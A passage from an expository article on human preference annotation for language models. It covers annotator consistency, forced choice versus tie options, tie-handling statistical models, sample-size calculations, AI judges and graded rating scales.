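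None of these numbers measures bias by itself, because a longer answer may be more useful. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compares ways of judging quality. Its team generated outputs at different levels of quality, and the better output was longer in 99.3% of pairs. People preferred the better output 66.9% of the time, but it is impossible to say how much of that was due to length. The team later brought back 12 annotators for 300 more judgments, this time making the supposedly weaker output longer than the excellent one. They still could not separate the effect of length from that of usefulness, because the longer version might contain more useful analysis.

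A clean test would need near-equal pairs that differ only in padding. The rewritten pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues come closest. Overall, people mildly preferred the versions without exaggerated features, which suggests that they don't simply reward extra words when they can compare them directly with a tighter version.

Annotators often don't finish reading. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, the words annotators skipped were mostly near the ends of responses, and they skipped more of the response they rejected. Eye-tracking data from Chang and colleagues also show more attention to the early part of a response. If the two notes to Marta differed only in their last sentence, some annotators might never see the difference.

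But stopping early can be sensible if one response is clearly worse from the start. Annotators who disagreed with each other had covered about as much of the text as those who agreed (57% and 58%). Neither team tested whether changing the opening of a response would change people's choices.

Lambert lists "prefix bias", in which the beginning of a response drives the preference, among the known problems of preference data. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's public website for comparing chatbots, does the same. Both cite *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025), but that study tested how reward models respond to a stated gender. The models compared two copies of the same answer, one with "I am a woman." in front and the other with "I am a man." One model, trained on legal advice from Reddit, preferred the "woman" version about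 90% of the time.

This reward model failure is weak evidence about annotators, because the model's training labels came from Reddit upvotes and no person compared the altered answers.

The *compar:IA* team also cautions that some of its voters may not read both answers carefully, and that some may prefer a model because it responded faster. Either behavior could plausibly settle a close call, but the team did not measure them.

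### Do people make the same choice twice?

A direct way to find weak preferences is to have annotators judge the same pairs again. In October 2026, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reported a small test in which ten participants returned after three days and rejudged 75 pairs without seeing their earlier choices. The pairs were answers to their own ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal memories and one without. The test measured whether each person preferred the same response both times, ignoring changes in how strongly they preferred it.

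| First answer | Preferred the same response again | Rate | Implied p |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 0.71 |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 0.85 |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 0.80 |

The last column comes from a simple model. Suppose that a person chooses their usual favourite with probability p each time, and that the two answers are independent. They repeat themselves if they choose the favourite twice or the other response twice, so

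repeat rate = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p, the probability that a label matches the annotator's usual preference, gives p = ½ + ½√(2 × repeat rate − 1). A repeat rate of 58.6% implies that p is about 0.71, so on this model roughly 29% of the "slightly better" labels would contradict that preference.

The model assumes that p is the same for every pair, which is unlikely. People would also repeat themselves 58.6% of the time if they had completely fixed preferences on 17% of the pairs and flipped a coin on the other 83%. Most labels would then carry no information, and a developer would gain a lot by finding and removing them, whereas every label carries some information if p is the same for every pair. Telling the two cases apart requires asking about each pair several times.

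The model also leaves out ties. The scale included "about the same", so a person who first answered "slightly better" could choose a tie the second time. Some of the 12 failures to repeat a slight preference may therefore be ties rather than reversals. In the full study, 18% of the judgments that the team kept were ties. If people guessed at random but called a tie that often, they would pick the same side again only 41% of the time, so the 58.6% is further from guessing than it first appears.

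Memory could instead raise the repeat rate. An annotator who remembers an answer from three days ago may repeat it to be consistent, which would make the preference look firmer than it is.

The sample is also small. With 29 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for the "slightly better" rate runs from about 41% to 75%, and this assumes the comparisons are independent even though they come from ten people. The difference between 58.6% and 73.9% could easily be chance. But it goes in the expected direction, and the team took it seriously enough to test their reward model only on pairs where the first answer was "much better".

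The team had used a language model to pick these pairs, selecting from 100 queries per participant the 15 pairs whose responses differed most in substance. People might be less consistent on unscreened pairs, although two answers can differ a great deal in content and still be equally good.

### The case for forced choice

Despite these problems, forcing a choice has one good justification, which comes from psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive. In a typical experiment, a faint tone sounds in one of two time intervals and the listener must say which. Listeners who feel sure they heard nothing often still pick the correct interval more than half the time. If the experimenter accepted "I heard nothing" as an answer, this ability would go unnoticed. Cautious listeners would also give that answer more often than bold ones, so the results would depend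 on caution as well as hearing.

With text, too, an annotator who thinks the notes to Marta are equally good might still choose the warmer one 55 times out of 100. Forced choices would eventually reveal this slight preference. A tie option is the obvious remedy for guessing, but it could hide the preference.

The Bradley–Terry model provides a second argument. Statisticians measure how much an observation reveals about an unknown quantity by its Fisher information. For one label and the score gap between two responses, this is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that A wins. It is highest when p is one half:

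| P(A preferred) | True score gap | Information per label | Standard error of the gap after 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.01 | 1.0 |

If A nearly always wins, the labels show that A is better but leave the size of the gap uncertain. Close contests give a more precise estimate of the gap, for the same reason that a chess player learns more about their rating from playing equals than from beating beginners.

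A precise estimate of the gap can still leave it unclear which response is better. If the true gap is 0.1, a standard error of 0.20 is too large to identify the winner, even though it is small in absolute terms. Pukdee and colleagues also find that larger margins make a scoring function easier to learn from a limited dataset. This is compatible with the Fisher argument because Fisher information describes how precisely one label measures one gap, while their analysis covers how efficiently a whole set of comparisons recovers the scores. That efficiency also depends on how well the comparisons connect the responses to one another.

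The defence from psychophysics requires a real difference to perceive, guesses that lean in the right direction, and enough repeated judgments to distinguish that lean from chance. In a tone-detection experiment, psychophysicists know which interval contained the tone, can put it in each interval equally often, and can run hundreds of trials. Annotation projects don't know the right answer, can't balance every irrelevant feature of two texts, and often collect only one judgment per pair. Under those conditions, a project can't tell from the labels whether a 55% lean is towards warmth, which is worth learning, or towards length, which isn't.

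*HelpSteer2-Preference* contains apparent evidence that forced choice does pick up fine differences. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still showed a consistent preference for one of them 45.5% of the time. The team took this as a sign that direct comparison separates responses more finely than scores do.

But guessing could produce some of this consistency. If annotators picked at random between "A slightly better" and "B slightly better", three of them would all agree 25% of the time. The team often had four or five annotators and kept the three most similar answers. With four annotators guessing, at least three would match 62.5% of the time. With five, at least three would always match, because one of the two options must get three or more answers. Real annotators had more than these two options, so the calculation doesn't show that they were guessing, but the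 45.5% needs to be compared with chance before it can count in favour of forced choice.

### How many judgments does a small difference need?

Even if annotators break ties at random, finding a small difference between two models takes a lot of labels. Say that people prefer model B's responses with probability ½ + δ. In a sample of n independent judgments, the share of wins has a standard error of about 0.5/√n. To count as significant at the usual 5% level, the observed share must be 1.96 standard errors away from one half. To pass that threshold 80% of the time, the true share has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. So δ must be at least 2.8 × 0.5/√n, which gives

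n ≈ 1.96 / δ²

Halving the difference therefore quadruples the number of judgments needed. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) uses the same formula with a higher chance of detection, 90%, which raises the constant from 1.96 to 2.63.

| True preference for B | Judgments for 80% power | Judgments for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 260 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,050 |
| 52.5% | 3,100 | 4,200 |
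| 51% | 19,600 | 26,300 |

Cohere's set of 800 prompts for testing Command A would be just large enough to detect a 55% preference, assuming one label per prompt and no ties. If annotators guess at random on a fraction f of the prompts, the observed difference shrinks from δ to (1 − f)δ, and the required number of judgments grows by a factor of 1/(1 − f)². When half the answers are guesses, the project needs four times as many judgments.

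Lee applied the formula to existing evaluations in January 2026. Of 34 pairs of models on Arena with at least 200 decisive judgments each, 6 (17.6%) had win rates within 10 percentage points of 50%. The median difference among those 6 was about 7 points, which requires roughly 500 judgments. Six pairs is a small basis for a general rate, but Lee also found that close contests made up 14% of comparisons in a dataset of generated images and 41% on a platform for comparing code, where people could run the programs before voting.

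Most Arena pairs were much easier. In the median pair, one model won about 82% of the time, and 26 judgments would have been enough to detect that. Lee attributes this partly to selection, since pairs with a clear winner tend to attract more votes. Lee also excluded ties, so these numbers are a best case.

Lee proves that choosing prompts carefully saves little money when the difference between two models is spread thinly across all types of prompt. In that case, allocating judgments in proportion to how common each type is works about as well as any other plan. When a few types of prompt account for most of the difference, a developer can benefit from running a small screening round first and then concentrating on those types. In Lee's data, the difference was mostly spread out.

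Switching to a different set of prompts can help more. For the same pairs of models, preferences varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt on Arena as on MT-Bench, a benchmark with a fixed set of structured tasks. But 3 of the 15 pairs were still close on MT-Bench, and their median difference of under 4 points would take nearly 1,900 judgments to detect.

Lee recommends starting with a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgments and using the result to estimate how many the full comparison needs. In one example, a model wins 56% of 50 comparisons, which implies that 731 judgments are needed. But a result of 56% from 50 judgments is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 42% to 70%. If the true rate is 60%, 260 judgments are enough, but if it is 52%, the project needs about 6,600. A pilot can show that two models are far apart, but it gives a poor estimate of the difference when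 they are nearly equal.

Lee's more useful advice is that a finding of no significant difference doesn't show that the models are equally good, though developers often conclude that it does. With 200 judgments and a true preference of 55%, an evaluation would find a significant difference only about 30% of the time, so a null result is likely even though the difference is real.

Another way to save annotators' effort is to avoid near-equal pairs. *Which Prompts Make The Difference* (2023) ranked prompts by how much two models' probabilities for their own answers diverged, and sent the most divergent pairs to annotators first. The top fifth of the ranking produced up to 54% fewer ties than a random selection. But a win rate on these prompts describes the cases where the models differ most, so two models that answer most questions equally well could look far apart.

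## What does a tie option fix, and what does a tie mean?

A tie option lets annotators who have no preference say so instead of guessing, which keeps some arbitrary labels out of the data. But annotators choose "tie" for different reasons, and the label doesn't show why.

### Five reasons to click "tie"

| What the annotator means | Example | What a developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Both are equally good | Two friendly, clear notes to Marta | Train the reward model to score them equally |
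| Both are equally bad | Two notes that insult Marta | Collect better responses to the prompt |
| Each is better in a different way | One note is warmer, the other more direct | Ask about warmth and directness separately |
| The annotator can't tell | Two conflicting answers about a drug dose, judged by someone with no medical training | Send the pair to an expert |
| The annotator doesn't want to do the work | Two long essays, judged after ten seconds | Discard the label and check the annotator's other work |

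Confusing these meanings can do harm. Suppose an annotator clicks "tie" because they can't tell which of two drug doses is right. A developer who then trains the reward model to score both answers equally is training it to reward a dangerous dose as highly as a safe one.

A reward model trained on comparisons learns only differences between scores, so a tie between two good answers has the same effect on its training as a tie between two bad ones. The distinction matters more when a company is deciding whether to release a model. A new model that ties with the old one may be ready if both answer well, but not if both fail.

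A tie between responses with different strengths can hide strong preferences. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who typed only "Potatoes" into Search Arena, a version of Arena for models that search the web. The user chose a response about cooking and varieties over one about history and nutritional value. Someone with no particular purpose might call it a tie, but a person writing a school essay and a person making dinner would each have a clear favourite.

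Extra buttons can separate some of these meanings. A "Both bad" button separates ties where both outputs failed from other ties. The Aya form also had an "Incomprehensible prompt" button for when annotators couldn't work out the task, so that a badly written prompt didn't count against either model.

In *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026), a benchmark of how well text-only models come up with ideas for images, annotators could call a tie if the responses were similarly strong or similarly weak, or if their advantages cancelled out. They were instructed not to use a tie to express uncertainty when one response had a clear advantage. They flagged problems such as cut-off responses and ambiguous briefs separately, and still gave a preference on flagged pairs when they could.

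Other forms use one tie option for cases that call for different actions. In *PARIKSHA*, "Both are equal" covered pairs that annotators couldn't analyse and pairs where both responses were garbage, so a high count could mean that the project needs different annotators or that the models need more work.

Annotators who didn't want to do the work are unlikely to admit it by clicking a button, so developers have to look for them in other ways, such as checking reading times or including test questions with known answers.

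### Do draws show that two models are equally good?

Leaderboards usually treat a draw as evidence that two models are equally strong. Elo, the chess rating system, changes a model's rating after each vote by

K × (result − expected result)

where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and K sets the size of the update. A model rated 200 points above its opponent has an expected result of 0.76. If they draw, it loses 0.26K points and its opponent gains the same number, so the gap shrinks. But if the user had asked for the capital of France, the draw would mostly show that the question was easy.

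In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether draws help rate models. They used three public datasets of Arena votes: 106,000 comparisons of 55 text models, 24,000 of 13 search models, and 30,000 of 17 models that can read images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes in each dataset were draws.

The team went through the votes in chronological order, predicting each result (a win, a loss or a draw) from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. They did this once with all the updates and once without the updates for draws, but still counted draws when measuring prediction accuracy.

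Skipping rating updates for draws improved accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and rating system. The average relative gain was 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for an online version of the Bradley–Terry model, 0.7% for Glicko-2, and 0.5% for TrueSkill. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the gains didn't come simply from using less data.

The gains are small in absolute terms. On the search dataset, Elo's accuracy rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Still, it is surprising that discarding a third of the updates helped at all. The result shows that pulling the two ratings together is a poor way to use a draw, not that draws contain no information.

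To find out when draws happen, Tang and colleagues sampled 3,000 of the text comparisons and had GPT-4.1 rate each query's difficulty and subjectivity from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest queries (rated 0 for difficulty) and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones (rated 0 for subjectivity). Highly subjective queries produced more wins and losses. The other ratings made no significant difference. GPT-4.1's ratings may not match what users found easy.

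The draw rate hardly depended on how close the two models' ratings were. It was slightly lower only in the 10% of comparisons with the largest rating gaps, with risk ratios of 0.89 to 0.96.

Lee, by contrast, found that ties on Arena were more common between closely matched models. Among pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, the median tie rate was 11.4% overall and 21.1% for pairs with win rates within 10 percentage points of 50%. The correlation between a pair's tie rate and its win rate's distance from 50% was −0.575.

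It isn't clear why the two studies disagree. Lee's analysis covers only a few dozen pairs of models, and few of those were close. The head-to-head win rate between two models may also measure their closeness better than the difference in their overall ratings. Tie rates are much lower in Lee's data, so the two studies may not have counted the same votes as ties. Together, the studies suggest that the closeness of two models may affect how often they draw, but that a draw can also come from the question, so a single draw is weak evidence that two models are equal.

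### Dropping ties or counting them as half a win

The simplest way to handle ties is to drop them. Another way is to count each one as half a win, as Cohere did for Command A. The choice can change the result considerably. If a model has 30 wins, 60 ties and 10 losses, its win rate is 75% without the ties and 60% with half-wins. The 75% is the model's share of the judgments that expressed a preference, while the 60% also depends on how many judgments were ties.

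Counting a tie as half a win for each side can make a real difference look smaller. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) calls the "no preference" option controversial. It simulated 10,000 experiments in which people reported no preference when a difference fell below a varying threshold. Splitting those answers evenly gave narrower confidence intervals than forced choice, but it underestimated the differences.

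Lee compared three ways to handle ties: dropping them, counting each as half a win for each model, and a pessimistic count that treats every tie as a vote against one of the models. For pairs near the close end of the range, the margin from 50% was 13.3 points with ties dropped, 10.5 with half-wins and 9.3 with the pessimistic count. By Lee's formula, detecting the difference therefore requires about 60% more judgments with half-wins than with ties dropped, and about twice as many with the pessimistic count.

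The figure for half-wins overstates the problem, because Lee's formula treats every judgment as 0 or 1, and scores that include half-wins vary less. Dropping ties also removes some of the judged pairs from the total. After allowing for both, the two methods need about the same number of pairs to detect a small difference.

### The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models

A third approach is to estimate the probability of a tie. In 1967 the statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper suggested that judges can't perceive very small differences and call a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold. This gives

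P(A preferred) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + θe^(r_B))

P(B preferred) = e^(r_B) / (e^(r_B) + θe^(r_A))

P(tie) = (θ² − 1) e^(r_A) e^(r_B) / [(e^(r_A) + θe^(r_B)) (e^(r_B) + θe^(r_A))]

Here θ sets how readily people call ties. At θ = 1 there are no ties, and the formulas reduce to the Bradley–Terry model. If the scores are equal and θ is 1.5, A and B each win with probability 1 / (1 + 1.5), or 40%, and they tie with probability 1.25 / (2.5 × 2.5), or 20%.

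The formulas also give the score gap that the Bradley–Terry model would estimate from plenty of data if a developer ignored ties, shown in the last two columns of this table. In the first of these columns, annotators had to choose and flipped a coin whenever they would have called a tie. In the second, the developer dropped the ties.

| θ | True gap r_A − r_B | A | Tie | B | Estimated gap with coin flips | Estimated gap with ties dropped |
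|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 64% | 16% | 20% | 0.96 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 0 | 17% | 67% | 17% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 35% | 58% | 7% | 0.58 | 1.64 |

Dropping ties exaggerates the estimated gap between two models, while breaking them by coin flip shrinks it. The error is small when ties are rare, but when they are common, dropping them can make the estimate well over one and a half times the true gap, and coin flips can reduce it to little more than half.

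Roger Davidson proposed an alternative in 1970, in which the chance of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. With strengths p = e^r, as in the original Bradley–Terry formula,

P(A preferred) = p_A / (p_A + p_B + ν√(p_A p_B))

P(tie) = ν√(p_A p_B) / (p_A + p_B + ν√(p_A p_B))

In Davidson's model, equal scores and ν = 0.5 again give 40%, 20% and 40%, but the odds of A beating B are always p_A / p_B, however common ties are. A developer who drops ties therefore still gets the right gap between the scores. Whether dropping ties distorts the scores depends on how people decide to call a tie, which developers rarely know.

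Both models use one number for everyone's readiness to call ties, and this doesn't fit Arena votes well. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found errors of more than 10% when they fitted the two models to Arena's tie outcomes. They then gave each pair of chatbots its own threshold, the sum of a contribution from each chatbot, and the errors fell by two orders of magnitude. That improvement is too large to dismiss as the better fit that extra parameters normally bring. The revised model still doesn't account for easy questions, because its thresholds depend on the chatbots and not on the prompt.

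### Training on ties

A reward model can learn from ties in the same way that it learns from wins. The loss for a tied pair is −log P(tie), which is lowest when the two scores are equal, so training on a tie pulls the scores together. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss cannot do this with a single label, because every label is a win and pushes the scores apart.

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) extends direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, to handle ties. DPO scores a response y to a prompt x as β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)], so the score is higher if the model has become more likely to write y than it was before training.

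For translation, the team had a model translate each sentence 32 times and scored the results automatically against a reference translation. The highest- and lowest-scoring versions became a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores became a tied pair. For summaries of Reddit posts, they trained a model on all the pairs, then treated the pair with the smallest score gap for each post as tied.

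Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring response marked as the winner, made the models worse. Adding them with the Rao–Kupper or Davidson formula instead produced models that performed about as well as those trained only on clear pairs and stayed closer to the original language model.

Training on ties also made the models better at recognizing them. A model trained only on clear pairs identified 87% of the clear pairs but only 33% of the ties when it used the Rao–Kupper formula to classify new translation pairs. It often gave one of two nearly identical translations a probability close to 100% of being better. The model trained on both clear pairs and ties with the Rao–Kupper formula identified 75% of the clear pairs and 72% of the ties.

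In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) looked at ties that may be hidden in forced-choice data. In one pair from Anthropic's dataset, a person asks for help with an outdoor running routine. The chosen response is "What kind of running are you interested in?" and the rejected one is "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?" Across ten reward models trained on the dataset, the scores for the two responses differed by an average of just 0.0027.

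Liu and colleagues assumed that people who would have called a tie choose at random when there is no tie option. From this they derived the shrinkage shown in the coin-flip column above, and they corrected for it during DPO training. With θ = 5, the correction raised a very small model's accuracy at predicting Anthropic's labels from 53.3% to 60.4%. A larger model trained with the correction won 55.8% of decisive comparisons against a model trained with ordinary DPO with Llama 3 as the judge, and 53.7% with Qwen2.

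These results are encouraging but weak. The small model's starting accuracy was barely above chance, and the team chose θ by comparing accuracy on the test data instead of estimating it from people's behaviour. A θ of 5 implies that people would call two-thirds of equally good pairs ties, which may or may not be realistic.

Liu and colleagues also had Llama 3 and Qwen2 mark the ties among the more than 160,000 pairs in Anthropic's dataset. Llama 3 marked 847 and Qwen2 marked 3,553. They then trained models on samples with different shares of tied pairs. As the share rose, models trained with the Rao–Kupper formula won more often against models trained with ordinary DPO.

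Both teams used ties that were pairs with similar automatic scores or pairs that a language model had rated equal, not pairs that people had marked as ties. Their data therefore leaves out the ties that annotators choose because they lack expertise or want to finish quickly. Liu and colleagues name the lack of human-labeled ties as their main limitation.

A simpler method needs no threshold. The ordinary loss can treat a tie as half a win for each response:

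L = −½ log σ(r_A − r_B) − ½ log σ(r_B − r_A)

This is also lowest when the scores are equal. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) use it in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* as part of a wider method for graded labels, and report that including some tied pairs improved their reward models.

### Do annotators use ties to avoid work?

Developers who leave out the tie option often worry that annotators will use it to avoid difficult decisions. Some keep the option but discourage its use, as Üstün and colleagues did. They adapted their instructions from *Which Prompts Make The Difference*, which told annotators to "feel free" to choose "Both good" or "Both bad". Projects with almost the same form can therefore encourage quite different tie rates. People also differ under the same instructions. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), individual experts' tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%.

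The best way to test a tie option is to have people judge the same pairs with and without it. Hui and Berberich (2021), in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, did this by showing crowdworkers a search query and two web pages and asking which page was more relevant. The team collected at least three judgments on each of 792 pairs with only two options, and again with a third option, "Document A and B are equivalent". They then compared the combined answers with grades from trained assessors.

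| | Without a tie option | With a tie option |
|---|---|---|
| Share of judgments that were ties | – | 39% |
| Agreement between workers (Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two people) | 0.498 | 0.253 |
| Sets of three pages with consistent judgments | 96% | 75% |
| Pages with different grades: workers chose the better page | 81% | 62% |
| Pages with different grades: workers chose the worse page | 19% | 7% |
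| Average time per pair, including reading | 34 seconds | 32 seconds |

The tie option more than halved the number of wrong choices, but it also replaced many correct ones with ties. On pairs with different grades, the combined answer was a tie 31% of the time. If the workers' other answers would have stayed the same without the tie option, their forced choices on the tied pairs were right about 62% of the time. This supports the argument from psychophysics that people who see no difference may still lean the right way. A single worker's guess would be less accurate, since these figures combine at least three judgments.

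The workers also disagreed about what counted as a tie. When Hui and Berberich merged "A" and "B" into a single "not a tie" answer, kappa dropped to 0.073, barely above chance. They concluded that each worker had a different threshold for naming a winner. This is a problem for the Rao–Kupper model, which assumes a single threshold.

The drop in consistency is less worrying. Nearly all of it came from sets of pages with at least two ties, where the judgments were consistent only 32% of the time, compared with 98% for sets with no ties. If A and B are too close to tell apart, and so are B and C, the difference between A and C may still be large enough to notice.

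Hui and Berberich concluded that forced choices were of higher quality, but that conclusion depends on how we score the 216 pairs of pages that the assessors had graded equally. If every forced choice on these pairs counts as wrong, overall agreement with the assessors is 59% without the tie option and 61% with it. If half of them count as right, agreement without the option rises to 74%. The workers' forced choices on these pairs split 47% to 53%, close to what random choice would produce.

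The experiment gives little sign that people used ties to save effort. The tie option made no statistically significant difference to total time, and workers took slightly longer to choose an answer after reading when they had it. But workers had to pass test questions to take part, which may have kept out the least careful ones. Comparing web pages for relevance is also simpler than comparing chatbot responses, so we can't tell from this experiment how often language model annotators use ties to avoid work.

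### AI judges and ties

Developers often use language models instead of people as judges, and some of these models rarely call ties. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues had GPT-4.1 judge 5,103 single-query comparisons from Search Arena. Users had called 20.5% of these a tie and marked another 11.4% as both bad. GPT-4.1 called a tie on only 4.25%.

The instructions may explain part of the gap. They defined a tie narrowly, telling GPT-4.1 to call one if both responses cited the same sources and gave nearly identical information. They also included no separate verdict for two bad responses.

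The judge, GPT-4.1, made more serious errors because it named winners so readily. It chose the opposite response from the user in 1,102 comparisons, compared with 817 for a method that counted the relevant facts in each response and called a tie when the scores were close. But GPT-4.1 was better than this method at picking the winner when users had a clear preference.

A judge that rarely calls ties may still detect real differences. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 compared 7,000 pairs of responses and called a tie on 3.9%. On 3,662 of them, GPT-5 had given both responses the same score when rating them separately, although the reference labels favoured one. When it compared these responses directly, it named a winner almost every time and was right in 78.5% of cases, so most of these choices were not guesses.

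Some AI judges call ties too often. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found that language models comparing search results for relevance called a tie about 24% to 45% of the time. Each model was right more than 85% of the time when it named a winner.

Excluding ties can also make a judge appear more reliable. *WebDevJudge* (2025), which tests AI judges on web development, found that every judge agreed with people substantially more often when ties were left out. An agreement rate that excludes ties is therefore little evidence of how a judge handles near-equal pairs.

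A judge's overall tie rate is hard to interpret without knowing what kinds of pairs it compared. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) therefore sorts the pairs in advance. In some pairs, the responses have the same content, but only one displays what look like citations. A tie is the correct answer here and shows that the judge ignored the apparent citations. When the responses differ moderately in quality, a tie means that the judge missed the difference. When they differ only slightly, a tie may be reasonable.

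## How reliably do people use graded scales?

A graded scale collects more information than a binary choice, but the extra information is only useful if people use the points in roughly the same way, and they often don't. Some of the resulting problems affect only pointwise ratings, while others also affect comparative Likert scales.

### Ordered points with unknown distances

The points on a rating scale have an order, but the distances between them are unknown. Statisticians call such data ordinal. Averaging the ratings assumes they are interval data, in which the steps are equal, as with degrees Celsius.

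If an annotator gives two notes from model X a 3 each, and two notes from model Y a 1 and a 5, both models average 3. But this annotator gives a 1 only to notes that insult Marta, and sees the step from 1 to 2 as three times as large as any other. If every other step is worth one point, the scores from 1 to 5 are worth 0, 3, 4, 5 and 6 to the annotator, so X averages 4 and Y averages 3. The annotator prefers X, even though the average ratings are tied.

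Even when the steps are equal, rounding can reverse a preference, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) prove in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*. Suppose a person values X's two notes at 3.0 each and Y's at 2.1 and 3.1, but rounds each value up to a whole number when rating. X gets 3 and 3, and Y gets 3 and 4. Y's average rating is higher, 3.5 to 3.0, although the person values X's notes more on average, 3.0 to 2.6. This can happen only when the true averages are less than a point apart, as they often are when developers compare a model with a slightly improved version. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also cite a survey of 38 papers that used Likert scales. Researchers treated the points as evenly spaced in 31 of them, but justified this in only one.

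Comparative scales have the same problem. If one annotator answers "A much better" and three answer "B slightly better", the result depends on how heavily "much" is weighted relative to "slightly". If "much" has three times the weight, the average is zero. With twice the weight B wins, and with five times the weight A wins.

### Severity and response style

Some annotators are harsher than others. Suppose X's notes deserve a 4 and Y's a 3, but a harsh annotator scores all of X's notes one point too low and a lenient one scores all of Y's one point too high. Y then beats X by 4 to 3.

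In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of generative AI and creative teamwork, four raters scored proposals, and their mean scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36. Because every rater scored every proposal, these differences cancelled out when the researchers compared teams. They still brought Krippendorff's α, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, close to zero, even though the raters' scores for the teams correlated at 0.35 to 0.55. A low α can therefore mean that raters agree to some extent about which items are better but not about what score to give them.

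Annotator severity is a problem only for pointwise ratings. In a side-by-side comparison, an annotator who would take a point off both outputs still sees the same difference between them.

Annotators also differ in how readily they use the ends of a scale. Suppose a cautious annotator gives note A a 4 and note B a 3, while a bold one gives A a 1 and B a 5. Each prefers a different note, but B wins by 4.0 to 2.5 on average because the bold annotator's opinion counts for more. The same thing happens on a comparative scale when one person answers "A slightly better" and the other "B much better".

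Many people choose scores near the middle of the scale. If an annotator gives 80 of 100 responses a 3, ten a 2 and ten a 4, two responses picked at random will have the same score about two-thirds of the time. On a comparative scale, the equivalent habit is to call almost every difference slight. The labels may still show which response the annotator preferred, but they no longer separate small differences from large ones.

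Other groups favour the top of the scale. Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, studied 3,608 conversations between Amazon Alexa customers and a chatbot. Asked how likely they were to talk to it again, customers gave the top score of 5 in 44% of conversations. An expert reviewed 50 of the conversations scored 5 and gave 27 of them a 4 or less. Some of these differences may be real, since the customers knew better than the expert whether they wanted to talk to the chatbot again.

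### Standards that shift over time

People also change how they use a scale. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) had crowdworkers rate how positive or negative words and short phrases were, from −4 to 4. Workers saw 180 of the terms twice, a few minutes to a few days apart. They changed their rating 37% of the time, by an average of 1.27 points when they did, and more often after longer gaps.

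People's ratings vary partly because of what they have just seen. An annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that they tended to give texts lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective ones in a row.

If an annotator becomes half a point stricter after lunch, a model rated only in the afternoon loses half a point. Mixing the models' responses at random spreads the loss between them. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of antithesis in research papers, two people labeled whether examples were annoying. One annotator's rate of "annoying" labels for 2026 papers jumped from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches labeled on different days. The items came in random order, so the jump affected the overall rate more than comparisons between groups of papers. Random order protects scale ratings in the same way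 as these categorical labels.

Side-by-side comparison protects better against changes in an annotator's strictness than rating responses one at a time, because the annotator judges both responses at the same moment. A general change in strictness doesn't affect which response wins, but it can affect how much better the annotator says it is. After twenty pairs in which one response is gibberish, an annotator may choose "slightly better" for a difference they would have rated "much better" that morning.

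Fatigue can affect any kind of label. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) measured runs in which each of three annotators gave the same label to consecutive texts. The average run grew from about 1.4–1.5 labels in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches. Two of the annotators also produced more runs of five or more labels in the later batches, where agreement fell most steeply. It looks like the annotators were paying less attention, though runs would also get longer if the later batches contained more texts of the same kind.

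### What "slightly" and "much" mean

Suppose two annotators both think the warm note to Marta is 10 points better than the direct one on a private 100-point scale. The first says "much better" for any difference above 5, and the second only for differences above 30. With the usual codes, the first records a 3 and the second a 1, although they agree on how much better the warm note is.

Verbal labels cause the same problem in pointwise ratings. *Baby Bear* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes one reviewer who gives five stars to any product that is "not bad" and another who saves them for products that exceed expectations. Comparing two products removes this disagreement, but a graded comparison introduces a new one about what counts as a big difference.

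### How fifteen experts judged 150 paintings

The expert aesthetics study in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, published in May 2026, shows how much even specialists can disagree. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting judged 150 paintings: 50 of flowers and birds, 50 landscapes and 50 of figures. Each category had its own panel of five. The experts first rated every painting in their category from 1 to 5 on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After a two-day break, they compared 612 pairs of the same paintings on the same criteria, choosing A, B or a tie.

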